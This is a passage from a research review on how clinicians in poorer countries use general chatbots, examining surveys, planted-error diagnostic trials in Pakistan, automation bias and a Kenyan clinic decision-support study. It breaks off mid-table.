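The Indian sample is also small. The 2025 edition had 275 Indian respondents, according to IBEF's *40% of Indian clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). If the 2026 edition had about as many, the 54% is based on at most 130 people, and chance alone could move it by 8 or 9 points either way. The rise from 12% in 2024 to over 40% in 2025 is too large for chance to explain, although a change in who answered might explain some of it. Elsevier also sells clinical AI tools that compete with general chatbots, so its warnings about general tools are partly advertising, though this is no reason to think the percentages are wrong.

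Shuvo and Trisha (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Bangladeshi Doctors*, asked more directly about patients. They posted a questionnaire in a WhatsApp group of about 500 doctors, and 58 replied. Only 8 said they never used AI in clinical practice. When asked about clinical uses, 35 chose analysing symptoms, 31 support with a diagnosis, 23 planning tests and 23 help with treatment. ChatGPT was the most popular product, with 54 users, followed by Claude with 7 and Gemini with 5.

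These answers are good evidence that some doctors in Bangladesh use general chatbots in the way that matters for safety, but almost no evidence of how many do. Fifty of the 58 respondents used AI clinically at least sometimes. If none of the doctors who did not answer the questionnaire used it that way, the true share in the group would be 10%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were in postgraduate training, and none was a general practitioner, the kind of doctor most likely to work without a specialist nearby.

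The frequency question was also too coarse. Two thirds of the doctors said they used AI in clinical practice "less than 50%" of the time, which could mean asking about one patient a year or 12 patients a day.

### Africa

The African surveys have better samples but less useful questions. For *Utilisation of ChatGPT and other Artificial Intelligence tools among medical faculty* (2025), Mukunya, Nantale and colleagues had research assistants hand out paper questionnaires at four public universities in Uganda in late 2023. They reached 224 of the 304 teaching staff, or 74%, compared with the 12% who replied in Bangladesh. The sample therefore includes people who would not have clicked on a link about AI.

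Of the 224 staff, 142 (63%) had ever used "AI tools such as ChatGPT". The staff included anatomists and biochemists as well as clinicians, and the uses they named were mostly academic, such as writing research papers, summarising and setting exams. The result shows that Ugandan medical teachers took up chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the survey did not measure whether any of them had asked a chatbot about a patient.

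In October 2024, researchers surveyed fellows of the West African College of Physicians, who are senior specialists, at a meeting in Nigeria. According to *Artificial intelligence awareness, usage, and readiness*, 84% were familiar with AI's potential in medicine, but few had adopted it in clinical work. ChatGPT was the tool they knew best. When asked how often they used AI in medical education, rather than in clinical work, the largest group (41%) answered "sometimes". Senior specialists have less need of a chatbot's opinion than other clinicians, so their low clinical use may not reflect how often village nurses, for example, use chatbots.

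There is much less information about nurses and community health workers. Registered nurses made up 5 of the 115 respondents in the 21-country survey, and nurses and allied professions together made up 42 of the 747 in the Ecuador-centred one. The Lagos study by Munnee and colleagues included community health extension workers, but the researchers recruited participants to test ChatGPT's effect on their answers, not to represent Nigeria's health workers.

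These surveys therefore cannot show in what share of consultations African health workers ask a chatbot for advice. Use has probably grown since then. In 2023, 43% of the mainly Ecuadorian respondents had never heard of ChatGPT, which would be surprising today.

### Why clinicians turn to a chatbot

Surveys more often cover what clinicians do with chatbots than why they use them, so readers have to infer the reasons from the tasks clinicians name and their working conditions.

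*Delayed Use of ChatGPT by Japanese Doctors* (Kuribayashi, Chinen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed graduates of a Japanese medical school who must work in remote areas early in their careers, often with few mentors. Of the 162 doctors invited in late 2024, 46 replied, and 31 of these had used ChatGPT. When the users picked up to three benefits from a list, 13 chose better diagnosis and treatment, while 18 chose help with writing academic papers in English. Even isolated doctors, then, did not see the chatbot mainly as a substitute for a consultant.

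Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that clinicians in the United States often ask OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, about fields outside their own specialty. A community health worker handles pregnancy, malaria and injuries after a short training, so she works outside her expertise much more often than an American cardiologist does.

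Clinicians also use chatbots because they are fast. In the 21-country survey, 15 of the 47 people who named ChatGPT's most useful features chose quick answers to clinical questions. Many clinicians are short of time, and 61% of those in Elsevier's 2026 survey were seeing more patients than a year earlier. *How India can move towards responsible AI in health* (2026), also from Elsevier, describes full waiting rooms and visits that are shorter than clinicians would like. A nurse with five minutes per patient can type a question into her phone but may not have time to find the right page in a printed guideline.

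A chatbot can also answer questions that the guideline does not cover. *Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe* describes how health workers in Malawi responded to IntelSurv, an app that answers questions about disease surveillance. They liked being able to ask about diseases missing from their printed materials, and found that the app understood questions with spelling mistakes. They disliked its long answers (one complaint was that it "answers like a politician") and wanted it to work in local languages. Because these workers were trying out a funded project's own app, their comments explain the appeal of such tools but do not show how many people use ChatGPT on their own initiative.

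Clinicians in rich countries also use chatbots informally. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "shadow AI" and notes that research on its purposes is scarce. A commentary on that paper, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026), argues that physicians are adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them, which leaves early users to test them "in a vacuum". A health post in northern Nigeria has nobody to evaluate a chatbot in Hausa, whereas a Swedish hospital can evaluate one in Swedish if it decides to.

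### Free accounts and the alternatives

"ChatGPT" in a survey covers very different products. The version for verified clinicians includes medical search with citations. OpenAI launched it on 22 April 2026, and in October it was still limited to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). The company plans to pilot it in other countries through the Better Evidence Network, subject to local rules, but has set no firm date.

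In the United States, ChatGPT for Clinicians is for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. If OpenAI used the same list abroad, it would exclude other nurses and community health workers.

Before the launch, physician advisers reviewed 6,924 conversations with the clinician version, and OpenAI said they rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The figure applies to a product that a nurse in Kano cannot get, so it does not show that the ChatGPT on her phone is safe. It also includes no separate result for Hausa.

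A clinician can get a free account or, if she can afford it, a paid one. Condia, an African technology publication, reports that a subscription costs $20 a month and that about 3.5 billion people live on less than $6.85 a day. Someone living on $6.85 a day would spend nearly a tenth of their income on the subscription. Health workers may earn more, but they also have to pay for mobile data, which costs over 4% of income in Africa.

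A free account may run an older or smaller model. The Lagos participants used the free ChatGPT-3.5 on their own devices a year after OpenAI had given paying subscribers GPT-4. Companies also change the models behind free accounts, and they may switch a user to a weaker one after a set number of messages. If a survey records only "ChatGPT", readers cannot tell which test results apply. The choice of model matters a great deal in a smaller language, because the scores of the models in *HealMed* fell by 6 to 51 points in Zulu.

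Catalonia shows what happens where money is less of an obstacle. It is a rich region of Spain whose own language, Catalan, has far less text online than Spanish. The Catalan society of family medicine surveyed family doctors there, and Ara's *ChatGPT is the most used AI tool by family doctors in Catalonia* (2026) reports the results:

| Tool | Share of family doctors using it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.2% |
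| AXIA, an assistant built into the health record | 36.2% |
| Google Gemini | 24.9% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% |

Most of the doctors used free versions, and 57% used AI at least several times a week. The most common tasks were searching and summarising the literature (67%), drafting text (46%) and preparing clinical sessions (37%). A literature search may well concern a particular patient, so these categories do not separate seeking clinical advice from studying.

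The doctors had an official assistant, AXIA, in the software they use every day, yet more than twice as many used ChatGPT. So the lack of an approved tool cannot fully explain informal use, and providing one may not end it. It would help to know whether all of these doctors had access to AXIA, for how long, and whether it did the same jobs as ChatGPT. Uptake can be very different when an assistant gives advice without being asked, as the one built into Kenyan clinics' records does.

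### Who answers, and what they admit

Most of these surveys rely on convenience samples, meaning the researchers questioned whoever was easy to reach. People who use chatbots are more likely to open a link to a survey about them, and people without a good connection cannot open it. Both effects tend to make chatbot use look more common than it is.

A large sample does not fix this. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that 92% of 1,165 physicians surveyed in six rich countries and China in March 2026 used generative AI in their clinical practice. BriefGlance's *Elsevier Report Highlights Nurse Exclusion in Clinical AI Adoption* gives a figure of 57% for physicians in Elsevier's survey a few months earlier. Chance could explain only a few points of the 35-point difference. The rest must come from the choice of countries, the recruitment,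 the wording of the questions and perhaps a little real growth.

Cherrez-Ojeda and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 3.6 points for a sample of their size, but they add that this assumes random sampling, which they did not use. Dentists made up 27% of their respondents, probably because of the professional networks that shared the survey link, and the margin of error does not include bias from this kind of recruitment.

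Self-report, by contrast, may lower the numbers. Of the respondents in that survey who knew of ChatGPT and answered the question, 68% considered it unethical to use it as the only source of information for clinical practice. Clinicians who do this anyway without their employer's approval have reasons not to report it, even in an anonymous survey. Memory is also a problem, since few people could accurately say what share of their patients they asked a chatbot about last month.

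For these reasons, actual use could be higher or lower than the surveys suggest. Researchers would get a more reliable estimate by choosing health workers at random from a payroll or professional register and asking them for a count, such as how many of yesterday's patients they asked a chatbot about. Contacting people in person, as the research assistants in Uganda did, would help reach those who ignore online links.

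### The missing language

Of the surveys described so far, only the one by Ozkan and colleagues reports which language clinicians used with the chatbot. Of its 77 ChatGPT users, 71 wrote in English. Fifty of those 71 were not native English speakers, and only 16 of the 50 also used their own language.

This only weakly supports the guess that clinicians often ask in English about patients who speak another language. Almost half of the survey's respondents worked in the United States, where a Turkish-speaking doctor would naturally type in English. The most common use was writing papers, which researchers usually publish in English. The survey also dates from spring 2023, when chatbots were much worse in other languages, so some respondents might choose differently now.

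Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that poor English delayed the use of ChatGPT in Japan, because only 4 of their 31 users started before OpenAI supported Japanese in May 2023. But ChatGPT had existed for only five months by then, and the rate at which these doctors started using it rose gradually, from about 0.8 per month in that period to 1.3 per month over the next year and at least 1.5 per month after that. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so this pattern could have appeared without a language barrier.

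The effect of language on safety depends on which of the four routes a clinician takes. A survey could identify the route by asking clinicians about the last patient for whom they used a chatbot: what language the patient spoke, what language the clinician used to type or speak to the chatbot, whether the chatbot translated anything, and whether the clinician passed on its advice in another language. Without these answers, a health ministry cannot tell whether it most needs to test the chatbot's Hausa or to test how well health workers summarise Hausa conversations in English.

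### What usage records could add

AI companies already hold much of the information that surveys try to collect. Harvard Medical School reports on a study, published in October 2026, that used OpenEvidence's records. The study covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States, who sent 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. A language model sorted the queries by purpose and assigned 51.9% to clinical decisions, especially treatment.

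Records like these do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and they count queries as well as users. The share of clinicians in Elsevier's survey who used AI for work hardly changed between 2025 (48%) and 2026 (49%), but OpenAI said in April 2026 that clinicians' use of ChatGPT had more than doubled in a year. These findings could both be right if the same clinicians are asking more often. For patients, the number of questions matters more than the number of users.

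For smaller languages, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could count medical messages by country, by language, and by whether the user typed or spoke, and report which model answered. These figures could show, for example, whether nearly all clinical questions from northern Nigeria arrive in English, or whether half arrive in Hausa on the free version, which no survey has addressed.

It is difficult to know who wrote a message. OpenEvidence could identify the users in its study by profession, but anyone can open an ordinary ChatGPT account. In the invented case, the health worker's message about the pregnant woman could just as easily have come from her husband. A language model that sorts messages would have to guess, and its guesses would probably be worse in Hausa than in English. A company could check the sorting by asking a sample of users in each language whether they are health workers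 and whether their question concerns a patient.

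## Randomized trials with written cases

Surveys and usage records can show how often clinicians consult a chatbot, but not what they do when it is wrong. In a working clinic, nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore use written cases with known diagnoses. They give the same cases to a group of doctors and randomly assign the advice each one gets, so a clear difference in scores should come from the advice rather than from the doctors. They can also deliberately put errors into the advice, which would be unethical with real patients.

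### Two trials in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, led two such trials with GPT-4o. One, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared doctors who had the chatbot and conventional resources with doctors who had conventional resources only. In the other, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, every doctor could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but one group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors in both trials had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output.

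| | Access trial | Planted-error trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to May 2025 | June to August 2025 |
| Doctors | 58 (of 60 who started) | 44 (22 per group) |
| Task | Up to 6 cases in 75 minutes | 6 cases in 75 minutes |
| Average score | 71.4% with GPT-4o, 42.6% without | 73.3% with planted errors, 84.9% without |
| Adjusted difference | 27.5 points higher with GPT-4o | 14.0 points lower with planted errors |
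| 95% interval | 22.8 to 32.2 | 8.3 to 19.7 |
| Secondary result | 604 seconds per case with GPT-4o, 635 without | Right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases with planted errors, 90.5% without |

The adjusted differences come from statistical models, so they don't quite match simple subtraction. Both are large and clearly not due to chance. The adjusted difference in top diagnoses was 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6). The difference in time was negligible, at 6 seconds after adjustment (interval from 68 seconds faster to 55 slower).

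The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the registration of the planted-error trial, explains the scoring. For each case, a doctor names three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earns 1 point. For each diagnosis, the supporting findings earn up to 2 points and the opposing findings up to 2. The most likely diagnosis earns up to 2 points, and next steps earn 1 point if partly correct and 2 if fully correct. Akhtar (2025) registered the same scoring for the access trial in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*.

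Listing findings can therefore earn 12 points, more than half of the total, while a correct diagnosis earns only 2. Chatbots are very good at writing lists, so part of the 27.5-point gain may reflect fuller answers rather than better decisions. The score could also understate the harm from a wrong answer, since a doctor who settles on the wrong disease can still earn points for a well-argued list. The share of cases in which the top diagnosis is correct is closer to what matters for a patient.

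In the access trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it (interval 5.5 to 17.5), so the doctors must have rejected some of its good answers or failed to obtain them. In 31% of cases, however, the doctors did better than the model. Qazi told LUMS, the university in Lahore, that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Doctors with the same training thus underused good advice in one trial and trusted bad advice too much in the other. Both problems also occur in real clinics, where clinicians have ignored good advice in Kenya and filtered advice poorly in Nigeria.

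### Why the gain was so large

An earlier American trial found almost no gain. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors in late 2023, using GPT-4 and the same type of scoring as the later Lahore trials. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but the researchers had carefully refined its instructions, whereas the doctors had to write their own.

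The access trial can't show whether training explains the difference between the two countries. The American doctors had no special training, but in the access trial even the doctors without the chatbot had taken the course. The trial therefore measured what access to a chatbot adds for trained doctors, and training might have contributed a lot to that or nothing. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk, nevertheless attributes the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention".

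A simpler explanation is that the Pakistani doctors had more room to improve. Without a chatbot, they averaged 42.6%, while the American doctors' median was 74%. With one, the two groups scored about the same (71% and 76%). A chatbot that brings everyone to a similar level will raise the lowest scores most. This comparison is rough, since the cases and graders may have differed.

One trial fits this explanation. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* randomly assigned 249 doctors in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands to work with or without GPT-4o. *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning* divides the gains by type of task, and the table shows them in percentage points.

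| Country | Overall | Diagnosis | Investigation | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 18.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 27.3 |
| Indonesia | 10.7 | 7.9 | 10.7 | 15.7 |
| Netherlands | 7.2 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 12.3 |

The Dutch gain in diagnosis could be due to chance, like the American result. Management, meaning what to do for the patient, improved most in all three countries. This is encouraging for health posts, where choosing between hospital and home matters more than naming the disease. In harder cases, though, the gain in management was 12 points smaller in Kenya and 14 points smaller in Indonesia. The comparison also favored the chatbot because the control group had no online resources, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Big Unknown*. Some of the gain may come from being able to look anything up.

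American doctors also benefited on management tasks. NEJM Clinician reports that in a later trial with 92 doctors and five complex cases, those with ChatGPT did significantly better than those with only conventional resources. The 2024 result is therefore a poor basis for saying that chatbots don't help doctors, and the model used in that trial is now several generations old.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a much larger study by Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, cannot settle the question about training because the physicians were tested with GPT-4 only after the course. In the study, 326 physicians from 39 countries took a multiple-choice test, a 1.5-hour recorded course on AI, and then a second test in which they could use GPT-4. Most were general practitioners, and the largest numbers came from Saudi Arabia, Syria and Egypt. The average score rose from 56.9%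 to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

By the second test, the doctors had taken the course and could use GPT-4, and there was no control group. A doctor who skipped the course and pasted each question into GPT-4 might have improved just as much. The researchers swapped two sets of questions between groups, so an easier second test is unlikely to explain the gain. They considered a control group impractical because the course was the participants' main reason for taking part. But they could have let half of the doctors use GPT-4 in the first test too and still given everyone the course.

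Only 326 of the 1,665 eligible doctors finished, so the results come from unusually motivated people. After the course, participants were also more confident in AI's accuracy. That was a good outcome only if they had also become better at spotting its errors, and the study did not plant any errors to test this.

### What wrong advice cost

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsens during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The recommendation instead suggested ALS, a different and fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case.

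The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on each flawed case averaged about 28 points. Doctors with sound advice got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, and the other group did so in 76.1%. On the same assumption, the second group was right in about 62% of the flawed cases, which means about 29 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 flawed recommendations.

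About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If only those doctors were harmed, a flawed recommendation misled them about four times in ten. This estimate is rough because some doctors who caught an error in one case may have distrusted sound advice in another, so part of the loss may have come from cases with sound advice.

These were licensed doctors with 20 hours of training and more than ten minutes per case. A community health worker with a full waiting room would probably catch fewer errors. Experience seems to help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among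 very experienced ones.

The planted-error trial had no unassisted physicians, although Qazi's talk summary describes the loss as "relative to unassisted physicians". A health ministry would want that comparison, but the trial shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice, not that it is worse than no advice. Doctors whose advice was wrong half the time averaged 73.3%, far above the 42.6% for doctors without a chatbot in the access trial. This doesn't prove that half-wrong advice is better than none, because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too.

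Better evidence on this point comes from another kind of AI. Bihorac reports a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked without help. Wrong advice from a machine can thus make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone, although nobody has measured how often this happens with a chatbot.

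### Automation bias, or the effect of any wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the loss in the planted-error trial resembles the known effect of any wrong information and need not be automation bias. If the woman with drooping eyelids had arrived with a letter from a respected neurologist suggesting ALS, some doctors would have followed the letter, and nobody would have attributed their mistake to automation.

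The trial's design gives this objection considerable support. *Trust or Verify?* treats a bigger difference in scores as stronger automation bias, so any harm from the wrong advice would have counted as automation bias by definition. No group received the same errors from a human source. Deferring to the chatbot may even have been sensible for an unsure doctor. In the access trial, GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors who were using it, so deferring to it in doubtful cases would often have raised their scores. Planting errors in half of the cases lowers the scores of doctors who defer, even though deferring works well when the advice is usually right.

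However, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* says that trained doctors should be able to identify these errors, which it describes as subtle but clinically significant. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis based on a test that nobody performed has not checked enough, which fits the usual definition of automation bias. But the same doctor might be just as careless with a colleague's letter, so although the trial is good evidence that doctors checked too little, it is not evidence that they did so because the advice came from a machine.

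A different design could separate the two explanations. All the doctors would first write down their own diagnosis. One group would then get no advice, while the others would see a right or wrong recommendation, labeled as coming from either a chatbot or a human specialist. The wording would be the same under both labels. The harm from wrong information would be how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with none, and any additional harm under the chatbot label would be due to automation. Comparing doctors' first and final diagnoses would show how often they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

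Detecting a modest effect of the label would take more doctors than the Lahore trial had. With 22 doctors per group, the interval around that trial's 14-point loss extended nearly 6 points each way. The interval around the difference between two such losses would extend about 8 points each way.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that carried out part of this design. Researchers randomly varied whether internal medicine faculty believed that advice came from AI or from a human specialist, and the doctors adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate. This slightly favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but doctors could accept good advice equally from both sources and still be worse at catching an AI's mistakes than a specialist's.

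A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation does the patient the same harm whatever the psychological reason, and the reason doesn't change the trial's estimate of how often doctors go wrong. It matters more for predicting what happens in another language. If wrong information does harm mainly through its content, the same error should do about the same harm in English and in Hausa, provided that the clinician understands both equally well. If the cause is trust in the machine, the harm may depend on how fluent the chatbot sounds.

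The dispute also affects the choice of remedy, but evidently something can be done before it is settled. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) raised trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points (interval 1.4 to 13.9) by showing them cues about the accuracy of each recommendation.

### The point at which a chatbot stops helping

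A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still do more good than harm. Let *g* be the gain when its advice is right and *l* the loss when its advice is wrong, both compared with working without it. If a share *p* of its answers is wrong, the average benefit is (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *l*. The break-even point is *p* = *g* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 pregnant women come to health posts with danger signs and should all go to hospital that day. Without a chatbot, the health workers refer 70 of them. With one, they refer 90 if all of its advice is right and 30 if all of it is wrong, a gain of 20 or a loss of 40. If more than a third (20 / 60) of the answers are wrong, the women would be better off if the health workers did not use the chatbot.

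A language gap can bring a clinic closer to the break-even point in two ways. The chatbot can give more wrong answers. The break-even point can also fall, because health workers may catch fewer errors in one language than in another, or follow good advice less often when its wording is clumsy. The next table extends the example, again with invented numbers.

| | English | Hausa, errors caught as often | Hausa, errors caught less often |
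|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Women referred if all advice is right | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Women referred if all advice is wrong | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Break-even share of wrong answers | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| Women referred overall | 84 | 75 | 70 |

In English, 14 more women reach hospital with the chatbot. In Hausa, the gain falls to 5 because the chatbot gives more wrong answers. If health workers also handle the Hausa advice slightly less well, the gain disappears. The chatbot's answers are no worse in this last column than in the one before, so testing the chatbot alone would not reveal the loss.

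The rise from 10% to 25% is steep but not implausible. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers was about a third higher in Zulu than in English, and Claude Sonnet 5's was almost twice as high, though these were exam mistakes rather than wrong referrals.

The break-even point also depends on who uses the chatbot. If the health workers would have referred only 50 women by themselves, the gain from right advice is 40, the loss from wrong advice is 20, and the break-even point rises to two thirds. The same chatbot could therefore help a new community health worker but worsen an experienced midwife's decisions. The best argument for using an imperfect chatbot in a smaller language is that many speakers of these languages live where trained staff are scarcest, so right advice helps more and wrong advice does less harm.

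The harm from a chatbot's errors also depends on which cases it gets wrong. Errors on rare diseases that the health worker would have missed anyway do little harm. A language error can do more, because it can occur where the health worker is strongest. In the invented case of the woman whose baby was "sleeping", a Hausa-speaking midwife would probably have understood the remark without help. If a chatbot misreads it and reassures the midwife, it spoils a decision she would have got right. She is also well placed to notice the mistake, but only if the chatbot shows how it interpreted the words.

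The Lahore trials don't provide the separate values of *g* and *l* needed for this calculation. The access trial measured the net effect of GPT-4o's real advice, which mixed right and wrong answers. The planted-error trial measured the difference in effect between right and wrong advice, *g* + *l*, but not how much of it is loss. A trial with three groups (no advice, right advice and wrong advice) would give both values. To reflect the harm to patients, it should count missed emergencies separately, because better-argued lists of findings in several cases don't make up for sending home one woman who needs emergency care.

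### The language of the advice

The language of the cases and the advice is missing from the registrations and abstracts of the Lahore trials. It was very probably English, since Pakistani medical schools teach in English and the scoring follows an American model. The trials are therefore evidence about doctors in a poorer country, but probably not about chatbots used in Urdu.

The trial in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands comes closest to comparing languages, but its registry record and abstracts don't name the languages either. Even if the Indonesian doctors had worked in Indonesian and the Kenyans in English, the results could not isolate the effect of language, because the countries also differ in medical training, guidelines and how well doctors do without help. Researchers would have to vary the language within one group of clinicians. No published trial appears to have done this,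 or to have tested whether clinicians miss more errors in one language than in another.

Researchers could run this experiment without much difficulty. They could recruit health workers in northern Nigeria who speak both Hausa and English and give each of them a series of cases, some with advice in English and others with advice in Hausa, assigned at random. Some of the advice would contain planted errors, the same ones in both languages, and some cases would come without advice. The main result would be the share of errors that workers caught in each language. The researchers should also count how often workers rejected sound advice, because a worker who rejected all advice in Hausa would catch every error in it but gain nothing from the chatbot.

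The errors should include mistakes of language as well as medicine. A worker who knows the right dose can spot a wrong one in any language, but can spot a misreading of the patient's words only after hearing or reading the originals. The cases should therefore include what the patient said in Hausa, preferably as a recording.

Suppose workers catch 60% of the errors in English, about the rate at which the Lahore doctors got the flawed cases right. The researchers would then need about 170 judgements of flawed advice in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% in Hausa. That would take about 57 workers if each judged three flawed recommendations per language, or somewhat more if the same workers tend to miss everything. The access trial in Lahore was about this size, with 58 doctors.

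The outcome is hard to predict. Clumsy Hausa might make workers more alert to errors, or they might catch fewer because they learned medicine in English and seldom read drug instructions in Hausa. If workers caught errors at the same rate in both languages, a ministry could estimate most of the added risk from the chatbot's own error rate in Hausa. If they caught fewer in Hausa, even a chatbot with the same error rate in both languages would be more dangerous in Hausa.

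## Trials and field studies in working clinics

In a clinic, the health worker has to get the facts from the patient rather than from a written case, and a chatbot receives only what she writes down. Researchers have studied language models under these conditions in Nairobi and in Kano, the largest city in northern Nigeria. In both cities the model was part of the clinics' own record system, and reviewers preferred the notes that clinicians wrote with its help, but it is much less clear that patients would be better off.

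### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see patients of all ages. In February 2024 it added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinician pressed it, the system sent the patient's details, except their name, to OpenAI's GPT-4 and displayed the model's advice.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the 258,106 visits of the next eight months. Clinicians used the button in 4% of visits at the start and 47% at the end, after repeated training and much support from colleagues. They rated about a third of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. In interviews, though, staff complained about gaps in the model's local knowledge. It recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and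 tests the clinics seldom do, and it mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

Some clinicians used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will not ask for help they could use. For example, a clinician who has mistaken pneumonia for a cold would think the case was easy and see no reason to consult the tool.

### Fewer errors on record review

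In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o checks it in the background. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

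*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout of this version. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Clinicians with and without the tool handled a total of 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers March and April, after Penda had started coaching clinicians to act on the alerts. The shares of visits with an error are calculated from the published reductions.

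| Part of the visit | Error without the tool | Error with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Even with the tool, about half of the visits had a treatment error by the panel's standard. That figure is unreliable because doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this disagreement does not favour either group, so it can't explain why clinicians with the tool did better.

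When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the call.

Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. In three of these, the model had produced an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. One of the three patients was an infant with low oxygen who died. The alerts had recommended giving oxygen, but at that early stage they did not appear reliably on the screen. In three other cases the model's output included no safer option, and in one of them a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. Korom and colleagues found no case of the advice itself causing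 harm. However, staff could report only the problems they noticed, and OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### A randomized trial with an uncertain answer

Four days after that rollout ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a randomized trial of the same tool in all 16 clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, decided which patients had a treatment failure. Treatment failures included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

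Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But the main analysis, which adjusts for the clinic and the clinical officer, gives an odds ratio of 0.77. Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so this means about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

The change of direction can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, even though it looks suspicious. The next table shows this with invented numbers.

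| | Patients without the tool | Failures | Patients with the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
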